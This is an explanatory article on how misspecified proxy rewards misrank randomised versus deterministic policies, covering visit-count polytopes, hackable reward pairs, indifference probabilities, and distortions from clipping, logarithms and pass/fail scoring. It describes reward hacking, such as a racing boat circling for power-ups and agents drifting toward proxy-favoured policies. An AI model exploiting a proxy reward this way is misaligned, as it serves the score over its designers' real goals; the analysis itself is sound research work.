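# How Misspecified Rewards Misrank Randomised and Deterministic Policies

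## Policies, rewards and how a reward ranks policies

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Reward is a number that the agent receives after each action. Designers specify the task by choosing the reward function, the rule that assigns these numbers. Few real tasks can be captured fully by such a rule, so the function that designers write down or fit to human feedback usually only approximates what they want. Reward hacking occurs when an agent scores well on the approximation and badly on the real goal. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) mentions a racing game in which a boat spun in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track.

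In the boat's case, the approximation gave a high score to a deterministic policy that the designers did not want. A less visible fault is that a reward function can rank every deterministic policy correctly and still misrank the randomised policies that mix them. Randomised policies are common in practice because learning agents often choose actions by chance to find out which ones earn high reward.

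### The Markov decision process

The standard model of an agent's situation is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state for every state and action, a distribution over starting states, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A Markov reward likewise depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. Averaging it over the possible next states gives a function R(s, a) of state and action alone, which is the form Skalse and colleagues use. They also assume that there are finitely many states and actions, that there are at least two actions, that the discount factor is below 1, and that the agent can reach every state. The results below rest on the same assumptions.

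Suppose a delivery robot starts each morning at its depot and chooses one of three routes: the canal path, the main road or the hill track. It returns to the depot by evening. This MDP has one state, three actions that all lead back to that state, and a discount factor of 0.9.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A deterministic policy always picks the same action in a given state, so the robot has three of them, one per route. A randomised policy, also called a stochastic policy, picks actions by chance in at least one state. For example, the robot could toss a coin every morning to choose between the canal path and the hill track. It has infinitely many randomised policies, one for every way of dividing the probability among two or three routes.

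The value of a policy is the expected discounted sum of the rewards it earns. The first day's reward counts in full, the second day's counts 0.9 times, the third day's 0.81 times, and so on, which keeps an endless sum finite. These weights add up to 1/(1 − γ), here 10. Where neither the reward nor the policy depends on the state, value therefore takes the simple form that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives:

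J(π) = 1/(1 − γ) × Σ R(a) π(a)

Here π(a) is the probability of action a. For the robot, value is ten times the average daily reward.

The true reward expresses what the designers want, and the proxy reward is the one they use to train or rank the agent. Suppose the robot's owners want parcels to arrive intact, but the robot's scanner records only drop-offs. On the canal path the robot drops off ten parcels a day, all intact. On the main road it drops off seven, three of them broken. On the hill track it gets stuck and delivers nothing.

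| Route taken every day | True reward per day | True value | Proxy reward per day | Proxy value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canal path | 10 | 100 | 10 | 100 |
| Main road | 4 | 40 | 7 | 70 |
| Hill track | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Treating the true reward as a complete statement of what the designers want is a substantial assumption. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) assume that the reward function and discount factor represent the designer's preferences between whole courses of events, and also between probability distributions over them, with the higher expected discounted sum of rewards always preferred. A randomised policy has a place in the true ranking only because these preferences cover probability distributions. If the owners did not compare gambles by their expected number of intact parcels, we could not infer from the figures 10, 4 and 0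 how they would value a coin toss.

### Visit counts

The table lists three policies, and the robot has infinitely many. To compare them all at once, researchers describe a policy by how often it does each thing. The visit count of a state and action is the expected discounted number of times that the policy takes that action in that state:

F(s, a) = Σ γᵗ × P(the agent is in state s and takes action a at step t), summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

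The full list of visit counts is also called the occupancy measure. Some papers, including *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic and Scherf, 2025), multiply the counts by 1 − γ so that they add up to 1, which makes no substantive difference. Without that scaling, they add up to 1/(1 − γ). Listed in the order canal, road, hill, the visit counts are (10, 0, 0) for the robot that always takes the canal path and (5, 0, 5) for the coin-tossing robot.

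Value follows from visit counts by a short derivation, which RL Theory's *2. The Fundamental Theorem*, a set of lecture notes, sets out line by line. Start from the expected discounted sum of rewards. Sort the terms by the state and action that produced them. Every time a given pair comes up it pays the same R(s, a), so that number moves outside the sum over time, and what remains inside is the visit count. Hence

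J(π) = Σ R(s, a) × F(s, a), summed over all states and actions.

Value is thus linear in visit counts. If policy A's visit counts lie a third of the way from policy B's to policy C's, then A's value lies a third of the way from B's to C's. This holds for every Markov reward.

With more than one state, a policy's value need not be linear in its action probabilities. The RL Theory notes give a two-state example. In the first state, the agent can stay for a reward of 1 or leave for a second state, where it remains for ever. It receives a reward of ½ for leaving and for every step after that. If the agent stays with probability p, chosen afresh at each step, the visit count of staying is p/(1 − γp), and the value is half of that plus a constant ½ × 1/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.9, always staying has a value of 10 and always leaving has a value of 5. Setting p to one half gives only about 5.45, because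 the agent may leave at any step and can never return. Choosing between the two deterministic policies with equal probability at the start would give 7.5. The value is still linear in visit counts, since the count of staying is about 0.91 out of a possible 10 and the value is above 5 by half of that count.

Working with visit counts instead of policies loses little information. For every state s the policy visits, dividing F(s, a) by the total count of s gives the probability that the policy picks a in s. The same notes prove that any policy, even one that uses its whole history, has the same visit counts as some policy that looks only at the current state, given the same starting distribution. So a memoryless policy can achieve any value that a policy with memory can.

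### The polytope of policies

A policy can produce a list of visit counts if and only if every count is non-negative and the total count for each state equals the probability of starting there plus γ times the expected flow into it from all states and actions. These conditions are linear, so the achievable lists form a convex polytope, the many-dimensional counterpart of a convex polygon. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) prove in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* that this polytope is the convex hull of the points belonging to deterministic policies, so every achievable list is a weighted average of the lists those policies produce. The polytope lies in a space of |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions, where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions.

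For the robot, that makes two dimensions, and the polytope is a triangle. Its corners are the three fixed routes, (10, 0, 0), (0, 10, 0) and (0, 0, 10). A policy that mixes two routes lies on an edge, and one that uses all three lies in the interior. A larger problem, with ten states and four actions, has a 30-dimensional polytope and 4¹⁰, or just over a million, deterministic policies.

The proof by Karwowski and colleagues splits a randomised policy into deterministic ones by subtracting them one at a time, and the triangle shows how. Suppose a robot has visit counts (5, 3, 2). Because it uses the canal path, we can subtract half of the pure canal policy (10, 0, 0), the most we can remove without making a count negative. This leaves (0, 3, 2). Scaled back up to a total of 10, the remainder is (0, 6, 4), which still satisfies the balance conditions and therefore belongs to some policy, one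 that uses fewer actions. Repeating the step splits that policy into 60 per cent main road and 40 per cent hill track, so the original policy is 50 per cent canal, 30 per cent road and 20 per cent hill. These weights are obvious with only one state, but the same subtraction works in any finite MDP, where they are much less obvious. The process must end because each round removes at least one action.

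Conversely, *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves that the visit counts of a deterministic policy are always a corner. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) has the same result, in both directions, for agents that minimise a long-run average cost instead of a discounted sum, assuming that each policy eventually settles into a single set of states that it keeps revisiting.

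A reward function makes a policy's value a linear function of its position in this polytope. In the triangle, policies of equal value therefore lie on parallel straight lines. A linear function on a polytope always reaches its maximum at a corner, and possibly along a whole edge or face if several corners tie. Some deterministic policy is therefore always optimal, because a randomised policy's value is a weighted average of the values of deterministic policies, and an average cannot exceed the largest value in it. The RL Theory notes reach the same conclusion by considering a policy that, in every state, chooses an action that maximises the immediate reward plus the discounted best value obtainable from the next state. Any such policy is optimal from every starting state, and where two actions tie, the agent may take either one or choose between them at random.

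This limits what randomisation can achieve under a single Markov reward. A randomised policy may beat a particular deterministic policy, but it never beats all of them. The coin-tossing robot, for example, has a true value of 50, which is better than the main road's 40 but well short of the canal path's 100. The argument applies only to objectives that are linear in visit counts, so it does not cover the exploration and diversity objectives that Milosevic and Scherf study. It also does not cover a designer with several objectives. *Multi-objective Markov Decision Process* (2026) shows by example that a randomised policy can then strike a balance of expected costs that no deterministic policy achieves.

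### Reversals and hackable pairs

A ranking reversal is a pair of policies of which the true reward strictly prefers one and the proxy strictly prefers the other, where "prefers" means only "gives a higher value to". Skalse and colleagues call two reward functions hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains at least one such pair:

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

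Otherwise the two reward functions are unhackable. This can happen in two uninteresting ways, when the functions are equivalent or when one of them is trivial. Reward functions are equivalent on a set of policies if they rank the whole set identically, ties included. For example, counting the robot's intact parcels in pairs halves every value but doesn't change the ranking. A reward function is trivial on a set if it gives every policy in the set the same value. A scanner that recorded five parcels a day whatever the robot did would produce a trivial reward. A trivial reward never reverses another reward's ranking, but an agent can't learn anything from it.

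At least among deterministic policies, a more useful kind of proxy can exist between these cases. Skalse and colleagues describe a household robot that decides which of three rooms to clean, with a true reward of one point per room. A proxy that counts only the attic ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, which reverses the true ranking. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom causes no reversals. It is not equivalent to the true reward, because it doesn't distinguish between policies that differ only in whether the kitchen is cleaned. But as long as the robot either cleans a room or does not, the kitchen is never worth enough to reverse a strict ranking by the proxy.

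Ties do not count as reversals, and the definition treats the two rewards symmetrically, even though one is the goal and the other a proxy. Skalse and colleagues concede that the definition is arguably too strict. A policy with low proxy value and high true value is harmless if training never comes near it, and a hackable pair is, in their words, "far from a guarantee of hacking". A reversal also does not necessarily mean damage. Marklund and colleagues object that theoretical work on misspecified objectives typically fails to separate suboptimal results from catastrophic ones, and they propose starting from the value attained if no agent is deployed.

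The delivery robot example shows why the definition needs to include the set of policies. On the three deterministic policies, the proxy is equivalent to the true reward because both rank the canal first, the main road second and the hill last. Adding the coin-tossing policy makes the pair hackable. That policy has a value of 50 under both rewards, while the main road has a true value of 40 and a proxy value of 70, so the true reward ranks the coin-tossing policy above the main road and the proxy ranks it below.

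Both rewards still rank the canal path first, so this reversal would be harmless for an agent that fully optimises the proxy. Skalse and colleagues define hackability over the whole ranking because they do not assume that training finds the best policy. Training moves through policies with rising proxy value and may stop at any of them. A step from the coin toss to the main road would improve the scanner reading even though fewer parcels arrived intact.

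The proxy and the true reward rank the fixed routes in the same order, but they differ in how far the main road's value is from the values of the other two. The order of the fixed routes therefore cannot show when a proxy ranks a deterministic policy above a randomised one that is better under the true reward.

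## The basic reversal and the exact condition for it

The gaps between outcomes matter because a randomised policy's value is an average. Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with an agent on a line that can move left, stay still or move right, and is rewarded according to its position. The true reward follows a bell curve. The proxy is a step function that gives a fixed reward up to a point on the slope and nothing beyond it. Position A is close to the peak, B is further down the slope, and C is past the edge of the step.

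The agent starts at B. One policy stays there, and another moves to A or C with equal probability. The randomised policy scores higher under the true reward, but staying scores higher under the proxy, so the two rewards are a hackable pair.

Skalse and colleagues draw the two curves without numbers, so the values here are illustrative. The bell curve has a height of 1, and A, B and C are one, two and three standard deviations from its peak.

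| Position | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.607 | 1 |
| B | 0.135 | 1 |
| C | 0.011 | 0 |
| Coin flip between A and C | 0.309 | 0.5 |

The coin flip is worth more than twice as much as B under the true reward, but only half as much as B under the proxy. The true reward is a bell curve that is steep between A and B but nearly flat between B and C, so the agent gains 0.471 by landing on A instead of B and loses only 0.124 by landing on C. The proxy is a step function, so the agent gains nothing by landing on A instead of B and loses all of B's reward by landing on C.

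The reversal still holds when we add up rewards over time. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the agent stays wherever it lands. Both policies collect the reward at B on the first step, and the weights on all later steps add up to 9. The coin flip then has a true value of 0.135 + 9 × 0.309, or 2.91 using unrounded rewards, while staying at B has a true value of 1.35. The coin flip's proxy value is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, compared with 10 for staying.

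A designer who compared only the deterministic policies for A, B and C would find a tie but no reversal. Moving to A and staying there has a true value of 5.59 and a proxy value of 10, while moving to C has a true value of 0.24 and a proxy value of 1. The true reward ranks A above B above C, while the proxy ranks A and B equal and C last. As Skalse and colleagues remark, the step may well look like a simplified version of the bell curve. The tie is still a problem, because an agent that stays at B already has the highest possible proxy value, so the proxy gives it no reason to move to A.

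### A correct order is not enough

The reversal can occur without a tie like the one between A and B, as when the delivery robot's scanner misranks the coin toss. In a starker case, three outcomes have true values of 10, 1 and 0, and proxy values of 10, 9 and 0. Both rewards put the outcomes in the same order, with no ties. An even chance of the best and the worst is worth 5 under either reward. The middle outcome is worth 1 under the true reward and 9 under the proxy, so the gamble is better than the middle outcome under the true reward but worse under the proxy.

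Decision theorists know this as a limit of ordinal utility, which records only the order of a person's preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives an example of two 50-50 gambles, one between outcomes numbered 2 and 4 and the other between 0 and 5. The first has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. Raising the 5 to a 10 keeps the four outcomes in the same order but gives the second gamble the higher average, 5 against 3. If the numbers represent only order, both sets describe the same preferences equally well, so comparing the gambles' averages makes no sense.

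Language-model training has a version of the same problem. Developers often ask which of two responses to a prompt is better, but not how much better. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that no training method that relies only on such comparisons can always find the model the developer would most prefer, however many comparisons it uses. In their example, one model corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100. Another model writes slightly better answers to two other prompts, each improvement worth 0.2. The second model wins two of the three comparisons, although the first is far better overall. If users send the three prompts equally often, choosing a model amounts to choosing a gamble whose outcome depends on the prompt, and counting wins ignores how large each win is.

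Common training methods treat a response that people choose more consistently as better by a wider margin. Whitfill and Slocum object that nearly everyone would choose a response without an obvious spelling mistake over one with it, and about as many would choose accurate health advice over dangerous advice, though the stakes are very different. They therefore asked people what they would pay for the better response in each of more than 25,000 pairs. A model trained on these amounts predicted the amounts for unseen pairs with 56 per cent less squared error than a model trained on choices alone. The test somewhat favours the first model, which had learned from the same kind of answer that the test measured, but the impossibility proof doesn't depend on this test.

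### The indifference probability

How far must a proxy misjudge the gaps before it misranks a gamble? Let three outcomes have true values a > b > c. An outcome may be a single reward or the total discounted value of a deterministic policy, since the algebra is the same. A gamble gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst with probability 1 − p, so its value is

pa + (1 − p)c = c + p(a − c)

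As p rises from 0 to 1, this value rises steadily from c to a and passes b exactly once. Setting it equal to b and solving for p gives

t = (b − c)/(a − c)

The gamble is better than the middle outcome when p is above t, worse when p is below t, and exactly as good when p equals t, the indifference probability. The middle outcome also lies a fraction t of the way up the scale from worst to best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who likes Cardiff best as a holiday destination, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. If a three-quarters chance of Cardiff, with Amsterdam otherwise, is exactly as good as Bangkok for this person, then Bangkok lies three-quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff on their scale.

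Let t′ be the proxy's indifference probability, and suppose the proxy has the same best and worst outcomes as the true reward. If t′ is higher than t, the proxy wrongly ranks the sure outcome above the gamble for every p between t and t′. If t′ is lower, it wrongly ranks the gamble above the sure outcome for every p between t′ and t. For any p outside that range, the two rewards give the same ranking. When p equals t or t′, one of the rewards gives both options equal value, so there is no reversal.

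| Example | True values | Proxy values | True t | Proxy t′ | True loss at p = ½ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bell and step, per step | 0.607, 0.135, 0.011 | 1, 1, 0 | 0.21 | 1 | 0.17 |
| Same strict order | 10, 1, 0 | 10, 9, 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 4 |
| Delivery robot, per day | 10, 4, 0 | 10, 7, 0 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1 |

In all three rows the proxy overrates the middle outcome, so it ranks some gambles below that outcome when they are actually better. If the delivery robot instead had a better scanner, which ignored broken parcels but counted every parcel on the canal path twice, the proxy rewards would be 20, 4 and 0, and t′ would fall to 0.2. A robot that took the canal path on 30 per cent of days and got stuck on the hill track on the rest would average 3 intact parcels a day, fewer than the main road's 4. Its proxy reward would average 6, above the main road's 4. This scanner also ranks the three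 fixed routes correctly.

A coin flip tests only one value of p, so a proxy can pass that test and still misrank other gambles. Suppose the three positions on the bell curve are closer together, with A at the peak, B half a standard deviation away and C one standard deviation away, and the step ends between B and C. The true rewards are now 1, 0.882 and 0.607. An even chance of A or C has an expected true reward of 0.803, which is less than B's, and the proxy also ranks B higher. But t is about 0.70 for the true reward and still 1 for the proxy. With an 80 per cent chance of A, the gamble's expected true reward is 0.921, so it ranks above B under the true reward but below B under the proxy.

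In a problem with many states, p is the fraction of the way a policy's visit counts lie between the worst policy's (p = 0) and the best policy's (p = 1), rather than an action probability. The condition applies unchanged because value is linear in visit counts.

In the delivery robot's triangle of policies, the line of equal true value through the main-road corner meets the opposite edge at the policy that takes the canal path on 40 per cent of days and the hill track on 60 per cent. The proxy's line through the same corner meets that edge at 70 per cent canal. The proxy misranks every policy between the two lines against the main road. These policies form a smaller triangle whose base is three-tenths of the edge, so they fill three-tenths of the full triangle's area. For any three outcomes, this fraction is the difference between t and t′. But it is a fraction of all possible policies, and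 training may visit some parts of the triangle far more often than others.

### Gains, losses and the cost of an error

The condition also has a form that doesn't mention t. Compared with the middle outcome, the gamble offers a gain of a − b with probability p and a loss of b − c with probability 1 − p. It is better when p(a − b) is greater than (1 − p)(b − c), or equivalently when

(a − b)/(b − c) > (1 − p)/p

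The left side is the ratio of the possible gain to the possible loss, and the right side is the odds against the best outcome. A reversal occurs when those odds lie between the true reward's gain-to-loss ratio and the proxy's. If the delivery robot gives up the main road for a gamble, it could gain 6 parcels or lose 4, a ratio of 1.5. The scanner shows a possible gain of 3 and a possible loss of 7, a ratio of about 0.43. If the gamble is a coin toss, the odds are 1, which is between the two ratios, so the ranking reverses.

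Adding a constant to every proxy value changes neither gap, and multiplying every value by the same positive number scales both gaps equally. These errors are harmless because the ratio stays the same. If the proxy values for the best and worst outcomes are correct but the middle one is too high by e, the indifference probability t rises by e/(a − c). An error of 3 parcels in a range of 10 raises t by 0.3, while the same error in a range of 1,000 raises it by only 0.003.

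When the proxy wrongly prefers the sure outcome, the true loss is the gamble's true value minus b, which simplifies to

(p − t)(a − c)

For the delivery robot at p = ½, this is 0.1 × 10, or one intact parcel a day. When the error is in the opposite direction, the loss is (t − p)(a − c).

The loss grows as p moves away from the true t, while the proxy's margin in favour of the wrong option shrinks as p approaches t′. With true values of 10, 1 and 0 and proxy values of 10, 9 and 0, the gamble at p = 0.89 is worth 8.9 under both rewards. Choosing the middle outcome instead loses 7.9 in true value, although its proxy value is only 0.1 higher. At p = 0.11, the true loss is 0.1 and the proxy's margin is 7.9. The largest errors in this example are therefore the ones the proxy rewards least. This helps somewhat if an agent improves gradually, because the proxy pushes it only weakly towards those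 errors, but it doesn't help if the agent picks whichever option has the higher proxy value.

To ignore small reversals, Skalse and colleagues suggest counting a reversal only if the true values differ by more than some tolerance. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, which mainly studies errors in an agent's model of its environment, requires the differences in both true and proxy value to exceed the tolerance. With a tolerance of 1, the case at p = 0.89 counts only under the first test. Under the second test, the largest reversal in this example occurs at p = ½, where both differences are 4. For judging harm, a test based on the true difference seems more suitable, because a small proxy difference does not reduce the designers' loss.

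A small difference between t and t′ can also cause a large loss if the worst outcome is very bad. Suppose a gamble offers a gain of 1 or a disaster worth −1,000,000, and the sure outcome is worth 0. The true reward favours the gamble only if the chance of disaster is below about one in a million. A proxy that values the disaster at −1,000, perhaps because its designers capped extreme rewards, favours the gamble whenever that chance is below about one in a thousand. The two indifference probabilities are about 0.999999 and 0.999001, which differ by less than 0.001. Accepting the gamble can still reduce expected true reward by about 998, because the range of true values is so wide.

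### Agreement on every gamble

Suppose that a proxy ranks every gamble over a finite set of outcomes exactly as the true reward does, and that the outcomes are not all equally good. A sure outcome is a gamble with probability 1, so both rewards must have the same best and worst outcomes. Every other outcome x must then have the same indifference probability under both rewards, because otherwise any p between the two values would produce a reversal. Write t(x) for that shared probability, a and c for the true values of the best and worst outcomes, and a′ and c′ for their proxy values. Then

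true value of x = c + t(x)(a − c)

proxy value of x = c′ + t(x)(a′ − c′)

Eliminating t(x) gives

proxy value = α × true value + β

where α = (a′ − c′)/(a − c), which is positive, and β = c′ − αc. Mathematicians call this a positive affine relation. For example, proxy rewards of 30, 15 and 5 agree with the delivery robot's true rewards of 10, 4 and 0 on every gamble, since each is 2.5 times the true reward plus 5. Conversely, any positive affine change leaves every indifference probability as it was, because β cancels in the subtractions and α cancels in the division. It follows that two rewards agree on all gambles if and only if they have the same t for every triple of outcomes. In practice it is enough to check the triples that contain the best and worst outcomes, so ten outcomes require only eight checks.

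Economists reached this result from the opposite direction. According to *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, the ordinalists had argued that utility should not be a number. That threatened the idea of maximising expected utility, which is an average and so requires numbers. In 1926 the philosopher Frank Ramsey pointed out that a person's choices under uncertainty reveal more than how they rank the outcomes. John von Neumann later rediscovered the idea and published a simpler version with Oskar Morgenstern in 1944.

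Their theorem, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, rests on four conditions on a person's preferences between gambles:

- Completeness: the person can compare any two gambles.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C is at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- Continuity: for any outcome between two others, some gamble on those two is exactly as good as it.
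- Independence: mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, doesn't change which of them is better.

The preferences satisfy all four conditions if and only if we can assign numbers to the outcomes so that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected number. Those numbers are unique up to a positive affine transformation.

Continuity guarantees that an indifference probability exists for each middle outcome. Independence then lets us substitute the equivalent gamble wherever that outcome appears. Suppose a delivery robot uses the canal path on 50 per cent of days, the main road on 30 per cent and the hill track on 20 per cent. Under the true reward, a day on the main road is as good as a 40 per cent chance of the canal path, with the hill track otherwise. Substituting that gamble turns the policy into a 62 per cent chance of the canal path and a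 38 per cent chance of the hill track. Under the proxy, the indifference probability is 70 per cent, so the same policy is equivalent to a 71 per cent chance of the canal path. We can rank every policy by its equivalent chance of the canal path, and the two rewards give different chances only because their indifference probabilities differ.

A designer who already has a proxy can test its numbers with gambles, which von Neumann and Morgenstern used to find numbers that fit a person's preferences. The robot's owners could compare a robot that always takes the main road with one that sometimes takes the canal path and otherwise gets stuck on the hill. They would ask themselves how often the second robot must take the canal path for the two to be equally useful. If they answer 40 per cent and the scanner figures imply 70, the scanner overrates the main road. Asking the owners to rank the three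 routes would not reveal this. Whitfill and Slocum's payments serve a similar purpose but require the further assumption that value rises in proportion to money.

The test works only if the designers' preferences satisfy the four conditions, and people's preferences often don't. The economist Maurice Allais devised the best-known counterexample, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version with a hundred lottery tickets. Many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a lottery with 33 tickets for $2,500, 66 for $2,400 and one for nothing. Many of the same people prefer a lottery with 33 tickets for $2,500 to one with 34 tickets for $2,400, where the other tickets in both lotteries win nothing. If $2,500 has a value of 1, nothing has a value of 0 and $2,400 has a value of t, the first preference requires t > 0.33 + 0.66t, so t must be above 33/34. The second requires 0.33 > 0.34t, so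 t must be below 33/34, and no value of t fits both choices. Designers with such preferences have no true reward of the kind assumed here, and the indifference probability they report will depend on which gambles they consider.

Continuity is also disputed, because some people say they would accept no chance of death, however small, for $10. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the same people would presumably cross a street to pick up a $10 note. If that reply is right, the indifference probability in such cases is extremely close to 1 but below it, and a proxy has to get it right to many decimal places.

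These results concern gambles over a fixed list of outcomes. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, for randomised policies, any proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward produces some reversal.

### Why two outcomes are too few

A proxy that ranks the sure outcomes correctly can misrank a gamble only if there are at least three outcomes, because with two there is no middle outcome to misvalue. A gamble that gives value a with probability p and value b otherwise is worth b + p(a − b), which rises with p when a is higher than b. A proxy that ranks the two outcomes correctly therefore ranks every gamble between them correctly, however wrong it is about the size of the gap. If the proxy reverses the two outcomes, it also reverses every pair of different gambles between them, and comparing the sure outcomes is enough to reveal the error.

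*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves the corresponding result for policies. Suppose that the visit counts of all the policies under consideration lie on one straight line. Pick two policies on it with different visit counts, π₀ and π₁. The value of any other policy is then

J(π) = J(π₀) + k × (J(π₁) − J(π₀))

where k gives the policy's position on the line and is the same for every reward function. A reward function therefore affects the ranking only through the sign of J(π₁) − J(π₀). If two rewards give it the same sign, they rank all the policies identically. If the signs are opposite, one ranking is the exact reverse of the other, and if either difference is zero, that reward is trivial on the set. On such a line, two non-trivial rewards are thus either equivalent or complete opposites.

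The number of policies makes no difference. The delivery robot can divide its days between the canal path and the hill track in infinitely many ways, and the visit counts of these policies all lie on one edge of the triangle. The scanner ranks these policies correctly against each other, although it ranks some of them wrongly against the main road. The result also corrects a theorem of Skalse and colleagues that any finite set of policies with at least two different lists of visit counts allows a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable but not equivalent to the true reward. The theorem is false when all the visit counts lie on one line, so it needs an extra condition to exclude this case. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* describes the correction as minor because policy sets in practice easily meet the condition.

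The reversal can occur with only two actions if the agent faces more than one state. With two states, the polytope of visit counts has two dimensions. The agent can combine its choices in four ways, and one combination can serve as the middle outcome that a proxy overrates or underrates.

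## How a proxy comes to misjudge the gaps between outcomes

The delivery robot's scanner ranks the three routes correctly but still overrates the main road. Errors like this often arise because designers put the true score through a formula that compresses or stretches it, or because they fit the proxy to human judgements that record which outcome is better but not by how much.

### Compressing and stretching the return

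A policy's value is its expected return, where the return of a run is the discounted sum of the rewards the agent collects. Suppose a proxy scores each run as f(G), where G is the true return and f is an increasing function. This proxy ranks individual runs correctly but can still misrank gambles, because the average of f(G) usually differs from f applied to the average of G.

The shape of f determines the direction of the error. Take three outcomes with true returns a > b > c and a true indifference probability t, so that b = ta + (1 − t)c. If f is strictly concave, meaning that its graph gets flatter as it rises, Jensen's inequality gives

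f(b) = f(ta + (1 − t)c) > t f(a) + (1 − t) f(c)

Subtracting f(c) from both sides and dividing by f(a) − f(c), which is positive because f is increasing, gives

t′ = (f(b) − f(c))/(f(a) − f(c)) > t

A strictly concave transformation therefore raises the indifference probability of every middle outcome, so the proxy favours the sure outcome too much. A strictly convex f, whose graph gets steeper, lowers these probabilities, so the proxy favours gambles too much. Economists call a person risk-averse if their utility is a concave function of money. A concave proxy trains an agent to be risk-averse in the same way, even if its designers care only about the average true reward.

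Suppose the true returns are 100, 10 and 0. The last two columns compare a certain return of 10 with a gamble that returns 100 with 30 per cent probability and 0 otherwise.

| Score | Values for 100, 10 and 0 | Indifference probability | Sure 10 | Gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True return | 100, 10, 0 | 0.1 | 10 | 30 |
| log(1 + x) | 4.62, 2.40, 0 | 0.52 | 2.40 | 1.38 |
| Clipped at 10 | 10, 10, 0 | 1 | 10 | 3 |
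| Squared | 10,000, 100, 0 | 0.01 | 100 | 3,000 |
| Pass mark of 50 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |

The gamble's expected return is three times the sure 10, but the logarithm and clipping both rank it lower. An agent that follows either proxy here gives up 20 points of expected return. Squaring ranks this gamble correctly but ranks one with longer odds too high. A 5 per cent chance of 100 has an expected return of only 5, yet its expected square is 500, compared with 100 for the sure 10.

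Changing the units of the true return is harmless in itself, but if the designers then take logarithms, the units greatly affect how much the gaps are distorted. In thousands, the same three returns are 0.1, 0.01 and 0. Over that range log(1 + x) is almost a straight line, so t′ is only 0.104.

### Clipping, pass marks and saturating scores

Clipping replaces every value above a cap with the cap. Designers use it to stop rare, very large rewards from destabilising training. The graph of a clipped score is straight on both sides of the cap, so clipping is concave but not strictly concave. Clipping changes nothing if the cap is above the best outcome. If the cap k lies between the middle outcome and the best one, then t′ = (b − c)/(k − c). With returns of 100, 10 and 0, a cap of 50 gives 0.2, a cap of 20 gives 0.5 and a cap of 10 gives 1.

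A well-known example is the deep Q-network, a program that DeepMind researchers trained in the 2010s to play Atari games. They counted every gain in points as +1 and every loss as −1, so that the same training settings would work for games with very different scores. Clipping each reward separately, instead of the total, can do more damage than Jensen's inequality suggests, because it can reverse the order of even two sure outcomes. In Ms. Pac-Man, a pellet earns 10 points and the first ghost earns 200, but both are clipped to 1. The proxy therefore ranks five pellets, worth 50 points, above one ghost, worth 200.

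Pass/fail scoring is common when developers train language models on mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer. It can undervalue or overvalue the middle outcome, depending on whether that outcome passes. Suppose a complete repair of a faulty program is worth 10, a partial repair 6 and a broken program 0, so that t is 0.6. If the tests are strict and the partial repair fails, t′ is 0. A rewrite that succeeds one time in five and otherwise breaks the program then scores 0.2 on average, above the partial repair's 0, although it is worth 2 on average and the partial repair is worth 6. If the tests are lax and the partial repair passes, t′ is 1. A rewrite that succeeds nine times in ten then scores 0.9 on average, below the partial repair's 1, although it is worth 9 on average and the partial repair is still worth 6.

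Scores that level off at both ends have both faults. The logistic function 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), a common way to map any number to a value between 0 and 1, is convex below zero and concave above it. For three equally spaced outcomes, the true t is 0.5. The logistic score raises it to 0.61 if their true values are 0, 1 and 2, and lowers it to 0.39 if they are −2, −1 and 0. An agent trained on this proxy would be too cautious when the true values are above zero and too willing to gamble when they are below it.

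Whether designers notice such a fault before they randomise depends on the environment. If each deterministic policy has a guaranteed return, any increasing transformation of the return ranks these policies correctly. But if one route gives 100 on 30 per cent of runs and nothing on the rest, always taking that route is a deterministic policy with a random return. The logarithm would rank it below a route that always gives 10, so checking the deterministic policies alone would reveal the error.

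### What comparisons fix

When designers can't write down a reward function, they can fit one to people's judgements. Typically a person picks the better of two runs, or of two stretches of a run. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) identifies which reward functions would fit such judgements equally well, even with unlimited data.

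Some of the remaining freedom in the reward is harmless. Data can't determine the reward for a transition that never happens, but that reward never contributes to a return. Potential shaping is also harmless if it shifts all returns equally. It adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from state s to state s′, where Φ assigns a number to each state and zero to any state that ends the run. Over a whole run, the added terms cancel except for −Φ at the starting state. If Φ has the same value in every starting state, all returns therefore shift by the same amount and the ranking of policies doesn't change.

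Suppose first that people always pick the stretch with the higher return. Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number then leaves every answer unchanged in any MDP. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues also prove that, apart from changes to the rewards of impossible transitions, the only changes that could go undetected are those that keep the rewards in the same order and keep zero at zero. In some MDPs all of these changes go undetected, while in others only multiplication by a positive number does.

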